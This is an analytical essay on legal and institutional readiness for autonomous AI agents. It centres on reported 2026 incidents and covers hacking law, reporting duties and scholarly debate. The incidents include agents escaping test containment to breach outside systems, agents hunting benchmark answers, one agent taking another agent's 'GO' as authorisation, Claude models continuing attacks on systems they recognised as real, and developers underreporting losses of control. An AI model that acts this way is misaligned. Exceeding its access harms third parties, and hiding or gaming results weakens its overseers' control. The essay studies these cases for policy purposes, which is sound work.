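# Are law, institutions and professional norms ready for autonomous AI? What readiness would require

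## What preparedness means, and the 2026 incidents that tested it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or code, without a person approving each step. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent may search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else, continuing for hours before anyone looks at the result. Agents can now find flaws in software and break into computer systems this way. They also carry out scientific research with little human direction, which also strains the rules and customs of science.

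Most of the rules that apply to such conduct assume that a person decided each step. Prosecutors in a hacking case usually have to show what the intruder intended, and courts awarding compensation usually look for someone who was careless. Many people therefore think that law, public bodies and professional norms are unprepared for AI agents. Others think that existing tools are enough. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, took the second view in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, under general state law on public nuisance and unfair competition. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with cars and toys and arguing that nobody may build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, however new the technology.

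A society is prepared for autonomous AI if its rules, institutions and professional habits can prevent, detect, stop and repair harm as fast as it arises. Legal preparedness means that a rule covers the harm and someone is held responsible for it. Institutional preparedness means that an institution has the powers, staff and information to act in time. Cultural preparedness means that professionals know what is expected of them and do it. A society can have one of these without the others. A court may hold a developer liable two years after a break-in, although no official had the power to halt the test that caused it. Or a regulator may have that power and never use it, because the engineer who saw something odd in the logs did not think it was her job to tell anyone.

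OpenAI's leaders have a related idea, AI resilience. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, define it as the people, organisations and systems that let a society foresee, withstand, adapt to and quickly recover from the shocks AI brings. They compare it to road safety, where better roads, seat belts and traffic law made cars safe enough for wide use. The comparison works well for products but badly for internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model, in research or testing, before or without any release to customers. Police and road engineers can see the cars, but no outsider could see most of what went wrong in 2026 as it happened.

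### The incidents

In 2026, agents built on models from four frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) entered outside computer systems without permission. Several cases happened during tests run by Irregular, which developers hire to assess how well their models can hack.

| Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic's Claude models breach three organisations during tests with Irregular | 23–24 July, by Anthropic, in a review of old test records | Notices to the organisations on 27 July; public on 30 July | Anthropic |
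| May: Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular | July, by Google | Public on 18 September | Google, after a report in The Wall Street Journal |
| 18 June: an OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 11 August, by OpenAI | Notice to the government on 10 September; public on 24 September | OpenAI to the agency; the prime minister to the public |
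| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Within days, by Hugging Face; 19–20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, attacker unknown; 21 July, attacker named | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| A Meta model gains access to outside systems during a test run by Irregular | Irregular alerted the affected developers in late July | Before 18 September | Meta |

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI thought the test environment was closed to the internet. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way out, exchanged unauthorised messages and searched other companies' systems for the benchmark's answers. At Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, they ran code on dozens of servers, collected credentials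 and took a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

The test itself contributed a good deal to the agents' behaviour. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Much of the attack was also pointless. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring also checked the method. OpenAI's own version of the scoring did not, so days of intrusion did not improve the score. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

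One exchange in OpenAI's account shows how hard it will be to pinpoint where a decision was made. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, though other agents read the same messages and declined to take part. No person gave the go-ahead. Whether anyone involved had the intent that hacking law requires is discussed in a later section.

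Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from end to end, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had already reported the attack to the police without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI writes that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The discrepancy matters a great deal for judging OpenAI's monitoring, and no court has yet examined it.

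OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In every case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package online, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to extend its attack. An internal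 research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The research model stopped. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the open internet, then reasoned its way out of that conclusion. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and attacked anyway. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the newest model did best, but warns that three incidents are not an experiment. It regards the affair as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That seems too kind to Opus 4.7, because a wrong belief about its surroundings excuses an attack only while the belief lasts.

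Google's case became public in September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, said Gemini had mistaken three real websites for part of the test and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. Google had known since July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. It informed the three companies but not the public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's argument that it had no need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a strange standard, since Gemini had already accessed the companies' computers when it stopped. Meta has said of its own case that the model neither escaped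 a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

The Australian case had the mildest effects and is perhaps the most instructive. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine, a task that involved no hacking. When the Medicare statistics portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, so far as its review could find, no patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, but the government was angrier about how the incident was handled. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI gave notice by writing to a public mailbox for security researchers, and that five more days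 passed before the agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service.

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported other cases, in which Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations in early August. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth hacking incident. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 27 such incidents it had reported publicly by mid-November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* rightly points out that 80 losses of control are not 80 successful attacks. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found. If both figures are roughly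 right, however, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the incidents it knew about.

### What the cases have in common

No person ordered any of these intrusions, but in some cases people had ordered something close. Anthropic's staff told Claude to break into a system, believing it could reach only fictional ones. OpenAI's staff told their agents to exploit software, though not Hugging Face's. In the Medicare case, nobody had asked for an attack of any kind. How far the intrusions departed from instructions therefore varies, from a mistake about the target to a method the agent came up with alone, and a rule that suits one end of that range may be unfair or useless at the other.

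The cases also all began in testing or research, before the models reached customers. Developers often switch off safeguards in tests to see what the underlying model can do, which makes testing more dangerous than commercial use, at least until the test environment is properly isolated. Because the cases began so early, a duty that starts when a company sells or releases a model would have come too late for every case in the table.

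The Australian government waited 84 days to be notified of the breach. For the first 54, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done; it then took another 30 to tell the government. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, which a later section examines, could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Australia itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wants to know why government systems missed the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing either. Among the victims whose accounts are public, only Hugging Face, which runs AI tools over its own security data, noticed the breach itself.

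After the first two announcements, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned its clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Reports on Google, Meta and Australia have since weakened that caution, but by less than a simple count suggests, because the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases all go back to tests by one contractor, Irregular. It blamed human error, saying that the name of a fictional company overlapped with a real internet domain and that some test environments had internet access by accident. A single careless set-up can therefore account for a large part of the table. The base rate is also low, at six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic did that many runs in the ordinary course of testing, and a rate of this size will keep producing victims as long as developers test at this volume.

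Growing ability explains the attack on Hugging Face better than it explains the Claude incidents. When Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, it used 40 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a planted secret. Its more recent benchmarks test whether a model can discover previously unknown flaws. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had together produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 tasks before the July incident. These scores should be read with caution, because a model can score without the skill by looking up the answers, as the agents were doing in July. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of skill than any score, because it used previously unknown flaws. But the Claude models got into real companies with basic, well-known techniques, and much older systems might have managed that with the same instructions and open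 connection. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match its own before long. If that happens, rules that cover only a handful of large developers will miss a growing share of the risk.

### The four things a prepared system must do

Preparedness starts with prevention, which means using training, containment or a refusal to run the test to keep the agent from doing harm. In an experiment after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and controls that accompany its public product. These safeguards were already available in July, but nothing obliged OpenAI to use them, and in some tests they would have spoiled the measurement. Prevention in those tests depends on containment, which has to hold against the same ability that the test is meant to measure.

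A prepared system must also detect the harm it fails to prevent and alert someone who can act on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp that there was an improvised message board, or what it meant, and they let the evaluations resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes these missed signals. OpenAI estimates that automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate and concerns the monitoring it had in August, so it may overstate what was possible in July. Even so, the failure to switch on monitoring for the riskiest tests was one of habit more than technology.

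Preparedness also requires the ability to stop an agent after detecting a problem. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its environment again and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI's stated rule for the most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour is a long time for an agent that takes thousands of actions in a weekend. It is harder to say whether any public authority, rather than the developer's own staff, could have ordered a halt, and on what information.

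The last part of preparedness is repair, which requires victims to learn what happened, clean their systems and recover their losses, and the makers of the faulty software to fix it. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. But when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. Three days after sending its notices, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of its three victims. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves, but penalties that punish the developer do not by themselves compensate the company whose servers the agents broke into.

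## Does the law fall behind AI, and does it matter?

The belief that institutions are unprepared for AI agents rests on four claims. AI systems gain abilities faster than legislatures make rules, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to change. Existing rules assume that a human acted. Finally, courts and agencies cannot quickly add judges, officials and experts.

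Few authors defend all four. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) is mainly about speed, uncertainty and the years it takes to build a competent agency. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) deals with the human assumptions behind the rules. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) argues that governments lack the registers and procedures they need to find out what there is to regulate, and that these are more basic than good rules.

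### How far agents could advance before a rule applies

Illinois offers an example of the delay. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The law requires independent audits of large AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, just under 18 months after the signing. Researchers often measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow about 22-fold between the signing and the start of the audits. An agent that could complete a specialist's one-day task at the signing would then be able to complete a task of about one working month when the audits begin.

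Growth over 18 months would be about sixfold with a doubling every seven months, and about 60-fold with a doubling every three months. No rate is certain to hold that long, because developers could run short of money or computing power, or decide to slow down. The trend may also become too hard to measure before it ends, because someone has to design jobs that take people weeks and then time people doing them.

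Agents that can handle tasks 22 times as long would not necessarily do 22 times the harm. How much damage an agent does depends on what it can reach, how many copies are running and how well the target defends itself. The ability to work on longer tasks would have added little to the Claude intrusions, which needed only basic techniques and an open connection. It matters more for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents kept going for days.

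Delay also hurts some rules more than others. A duty to let an outsider check a developer's safety claims makes as much sense for an agent that works for a month as for one that works for a day, but a duty that depends on a number may go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its reasoning model, R1. The comparison is a little unfair, since the final run is only part of a model's cost, but changing the threshold would still have taken another bill.

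The European Union took much longer than Illinois. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce it against makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal followed product-safety law and focused on what each system was used for. Hadfield thinks this suited the AI of the time, when most systems had one narrow job, such as telling a malignant tumour from a benign one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models at the last minute.

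In this case slowness may have helped. If the Union had finished in 18 months, the time Illinois will take to get from signature to audits, it would have passed the Act the month before ChatGPT came out, probably with few provisions for the kind of model behind the 2026 incidents. Winter and Bullock have a different complaint, which faster lawmaking would not have resolved. They object that legislators fixed the Act's basic definitions in the text. For instance, the Act regulates models when it could have regulated the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

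### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge described this predicament, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could control it fairly cheaply but does not know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time society knows, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive.

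AI makes the early half of the dilemma worse, because even the developers may not know at first what a model can do. Hadfield gives the example of a publicly available model that researchers trained on insecure computer code. It also began to give vicious advice on unrelated matters, such as telling a user who was unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. Legislators would probably not have foreseen this.

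The dilemma applies to laws as well as technology, because a law is also easiest to shape before anyone knows what it should require. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which the United States tried to regulate home taping pre-emptively. Personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Winter and Bullock therefore oppose detailed rules for now and want governments to acquire information and powers before they need them.

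In practice, developers would report test results and security measures to a government office in confidence and publish the less sensitive material. The law would protect employees who warn officials of a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. An agency would decide which models count as frontier models, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Some rules would take effect only after a stated event. Winter and Bullock want governments to start early because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to handle secrets takes years. The burden on companies can be tiny. Under a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration and later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

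Winter and Bullock also think that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They argue that if AI may bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution, a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of helping is still worth the money. But the same reasoning would justify almost any programme with some chance of success, and it gives a government with few experts no way to choose between programmes. Cheap reporting can be justified without this argument.

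Even cheap reporting has a limit, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed, as the Medicare case showed.

### What officials can see, and whom the law can reach

Hadfield explains why governments know so little by starting with the history of surnames. The Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames on its subjects from the fourth century BCE, and European states later did the same, largely because officials needed to identify people to tax them. The political scientist James Scott uses the term "legibility" for a state's ability to see what it governs. Modern governments keep registers of companies, cars, pesticides, medical devices and lawyers for similar reasons. When Hadfield wrote, China had registers of algorithms and chatbots, but the United States had none specifically for AI.

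AI models are also unusually hard to inspect from outside. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but developers keep their best models inside the company, protected by trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and even the developers cannot fully explain how the models work. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Before deploying one in a country, a developer would tell the government in confidence how large it is, what data went into it, how the developer tested it and what risks the developer knows about. The model would not have to pass any standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, so the government could stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Hadfield also proposes registering individual agents and letting private companies compete to supply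 regulation, which later sections examine.

The register would not have covered the most important case of 2026, because it applies only to models that a developer wants to deploy. The research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, so penalties on customers would not have led to it being switched off. A register would have to cover internal use to help with such cases.

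Kolt worries more about whether anyone can be held legally responsible for what an AI system does than about whether officials can see the system. Suppose a founder uses AI agents to start a company. One collects market data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. The founder gives them their first instructions and then leaves them to work on their own. If the agents ignore the websites' terms of service, copy an invention or mislead the investors, they do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a person did them. But an agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it may be difficult to hold the founder responsible for steps that she neither chose nor knew about. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law because in practice they either comply with the law or break it.

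OpenAI's Medicare agent comes close to this example. Legislators have started to deal with the problem by analogy. As Kolt notes, two laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This defines the harm neatly but leaves open who should be held responsible for it.

Kolt expects that agents will eventually also sign contracts, bring lawsuits, and help write and enforce the law. Much of this concerns a future in which AI outperforms people at most things, and Kolt does not claim to know when that will come. But people are already using AI in their court cases, which allows a first measurement of the strain on an institution.

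### A measurement from the US federal courts

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studies plaintiffs who bring civil cases in US federal courts without a lawyer (pro se). These plaintiffs have to write their own complaint, the document that opens a case. Laypeople find this hard, but a chatbot can do it easily. The study covers about 2.8 million cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions, and compares those filed before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

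| Federal civil cases | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a self-represented plaintiff | 11.33% | 16.94% |
| Self-represented filings per quarter | 4,152 | 6,423 |
| Filings with a lawyer per quarter | 31,654 | 30,637 |
| All filings per quarter | 36,697 | 37,765 |

Before the release, the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterwards it rose by about three points a year, reaching 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the period. Cohen-Sasson found no statistically significant jump at the release but a much steeper rise afterwards, which fits a tool that spreads gradually. Controlling for the pandemic made almost no difference. Two of the largest increases were in civil rights cases, from 28.2 to 35.6 per cent, and in a mixed category called Other Statutory, from 11.2 to 19.5 per cent. The share hardly changed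 in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration cases.

The timing suggests that AI caused the rise but does not prove it. Cohen-Sasson also examined the text of 12,842 self-represented complaints in the two categories with the largest increases, and scored each on three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots use often and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over the earlier rate. Among complaints written without a court's form, that increase came to 13.9 per cent of the total, and it closely followed the number of ChatGPT users.

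If complaints on court forms are included, the figure falls to 9.8 per cent. That is too small to explain the whole rise, because the increase since ChatGPT's release makes up at least a fifth of self-represented filings in civil rights cases. Either people also used AI in ways that don't show in the text, such as to ask whether they had a case, or something else led more of them to file.

The complaints with signs of AI drafting looked more professional but were dismissed more often. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 in other freely written complaints from the same period. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Nearly half ended before the defendant answered. Plaintiffs rarely won in either group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many recent cases are still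 open, so these figures may change.

A court has to read a weak complaint full of citations before dismissing it. It is plausible that such complaints have added to courts' work, but total filings rose by only 2.9 per cent, and Cohen-Sasson did not measure judges' hours or waiting times. The claim that plaintiffs can adopt AI faster than courts is better supported. A plaintiff can start using a chatbot immediately, while a court must first deal with procurement, ethics standards and doubts about reliability. Cohen-Sasson recommends training court staff and sorting filings better, and opposes banning plaintiffs from using AI because some have good claims they could not otherwise bring.

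### Whether general law is enough

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson thinks the law is ready for AI and the danger comes from legislators who rush to add to it. He finds that people have marveled at new technologies, then feared them, then legislated, from the printing press to video games. The statutes tend to be bad because legislators cannot know where the technology is going. Large companies also have the most to gain from shaping the rules, and small ones struggle to comply. When Mississippi required social networks to verify their users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. And updating a regulation has become so laborious that agencies often leave outdated ones in place.

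Dickinson prefers the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case. Defamation is an area where it can adapt well. He cites a 1983 case in Georgia about a phone book that printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Nobody had meant to insult the garage, but libel law could still deal with the mistake, because liability depends on whether the publisher was at fault and does not require a human author. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that accuses someone of an invented crime, if its maker designed it badly or kept publishing the claim after learning it was false.

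He admits that fault can be hard to find. When a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may lie in the code, the training data or an interaction nobody could have predicted. But courts have dealt with this problem before. In 2013 a federal court in California let claims over the sudden acceleration of Toyota cars go ahead, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software bug. The section on compensation covers which liability rule would best suit AI agents and a UK legal statement on AI harms.

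California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports Dickinson, since it rests on general state law and came only about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. General law was at least available, but no court has ruled on the claims yet, so it is too early to say that general law is enough.

Dickinson has less to offer on what must happen before anyone can sue. Victims have to know they have been harmed, and in 2026 that depended largely on what developers chose to look for and disclose. A specific duty to look for harm and disclose it would fill that gap. Dickinson's warnings are a good reason to write the duty in general terms, without a threshold like the one in SB 1047.

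### Whether adoption is slow enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions have more time than the pace of research suggests. A new method has little effect until someone builds a product with it and people change how they work. With electricity, the last step took decades. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, productivity gains were still hard to find because factory owners had to redesign their buildings first. Generative AI may be similar. A survey found that 40 per cent of US adults used it in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

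Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators enforce some of that caution. Regulators can also add rules as new uses appear, as they did when they introduced automatic trading halts after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

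The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that society can ignore risks that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect benefits and risks to arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and conclude that the speed of research has no direct bearing on AI's impact. The 2026 intrusions undermine this part of the argument because they all began in testing or research. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without any business first reorganising itself. The court figures also suggest that individuals adopt AI quickly when they do not need an organisation to adopt it with them.

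Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they wrote before the July attack. They acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations. Against misuse they rely on resilience, in much the same sense as OpenAI's leaders use the word. For example, software makers would pay people to report flaws, and hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding their own. This approach has some precedent. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and defenders ended up benefiting most from them.

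They contrast resilience with what they call extraordinary intervention, meaning measures that restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies that did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. Their main example is controlling who can have powerful models. They think this would gain a few months at most, because rivals and open-weight models catch up quickly, and that the controls would have to keep getting stricter to work.

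Hugging Face's experience mostly supports them. Its own AI tools detected the attack, and a ban on open-weight models would have taken away the one it used for the analysis. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over the commercial models' refusal to help led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations, which will share open security tools. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

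Most of the other victims had no comparable defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is good at providing them. Resilience requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and cooperate, and they think decades of added vetoes and procedures have made this very hard. They therefore largely agree about institutional capacity with the people who call institutions unprepared. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says policymakers will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts", which those people think policymakers cannot do.

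The objection to extraordinary measures in *AI as Normal Technology* also has little force against rules for dangerous testing. The harm has already happened, the developers who would bear the burden were running the agents themselves, and a legislature could pass such rules in the normal way. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, notes that the paper's argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI is causing now. Those harms have included break-ins by agents since July.

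### Whether government should wait for evidence

Dean Ball accepts far more of the alarming premises about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and still opposes most new regulation. He was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan and thinks it more than 80 per cent likely that some form of superintelligence will arrive within 20 years. He objects partly on democratic grounds. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80,000 Hours, 2025) quotes him as saying that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the government responding to the people's impulses. He also fears that early rules will lock society into a bad path. For instance, restricting open-source AI might remove a future check on the power of a few large companies.

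Ball has since announced, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he will build a frontier policy team at OpenAI, so he now has a stake in the answer. But he made the argument before that, and it deserves a reply on its merits. He also doesn't think lawsuits after the fact are always enough. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he mocked the idea that a terrorist's legal liability for a pandemic would comfort anyone, sarcastically suggesting a lawsuit against Al-Qaeda.

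Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence reaches the public, because people cannot react to incidents they have never heard of. In 2026 it often arrived late or incomplete, and if California is right, OpenAI had not told the public about most of its losses of control. Ball's own principle is therefore a good argument for compulsory reporting, which would provide the kind of information that Winter and Bullock want governments to obtain early.

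Waiting also works only if the first harms are small enough to learn from. The harms of 2026 were small enough, and the four-month delay between attack and lawsuit in California did little damage, even though agents' task length would have doubled in that time at the rate assumed for Illinois. The same delay would matter much more after an attack on a hospital network or a power grid, where some of the harm would be permanent. Neither Ball nor his critics can reliably predict which kind of incident will come next.

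## Hacking law when no person intended the intrusion

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates from 1986, when it was safe to assume that an intruder was a person. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and victims can sue. Both must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and some claims also require damage or financial loss. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts and politicians want AI companies to face consequences when their agents hack, but that existing law may give no clear-cut answer. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the difficulty comes from the intent requirement.

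### Who accesses a computer when an agent does

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, was the first appeals court to consider whether an AI company accesses the websites its agent visits. It decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI agent, the Assistant, can find and buy things for the user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's shop. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts, reasoning that Amazon's refusal outweighed the customers' consent.

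The Ninth Circuit threw out that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system itself, and found that the user had done this with the Assistant's help. The result depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, and only the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

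The judges also relied on the Act's word for the offender, "whoever". According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), they took it to mean a person, which in law includes a company, and held that the Assistant was a tool, however advanced. The same court had earlier held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but that company's own systems had contacted Facebook directly. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people into criminals for shopping with an AI browser. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

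The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, so the case continues, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) and whether Amazon could enforce its terms of service against users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same post, is more worried. He thinks courts will now examine how much a provider helps its users, and that at some undefined point the provider will count as the one who accessed the site.

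Goldman also wonders what the ruling means for users. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and it guesses a password to see a travel agency's private prices. If the agent works like the Assistant, then under the ruling the user accessed the agency's computer. She would probably have a good defence, but it would depend on her not having intended the access.

The ruling does little to help OpenAI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside user, so if they were tools, only OpenAI was using them. Cooley thinks a company may well be accessing a website itself if it exercises more control over the agent or if its own servers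 contact the site. OpenAI had chosen the models and set the task, although it had lost practical control by the time of the attack. A court could instead find that nobody accessed Hugging Face because nobody chose to, but that would be perverse, because hacking law would then apply less to an agent the more independently it acted.

### Authorisation, damage and loss

OpenAI's agents clearly lacked authorisation to access Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had not given them permission to run code there, and they got in by exploiting software flaws and taking credentials.

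The Medicare case is less clear, even supposing the portal was American. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer exceed their authorised access if they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not if they misuse information they may see. The Ninth Circuit has also held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. Much of the information OpenAI's agent tried to retrieve was meant for the public. The agent would have broken the law, if at all, when it got around the block and saw internal file names.

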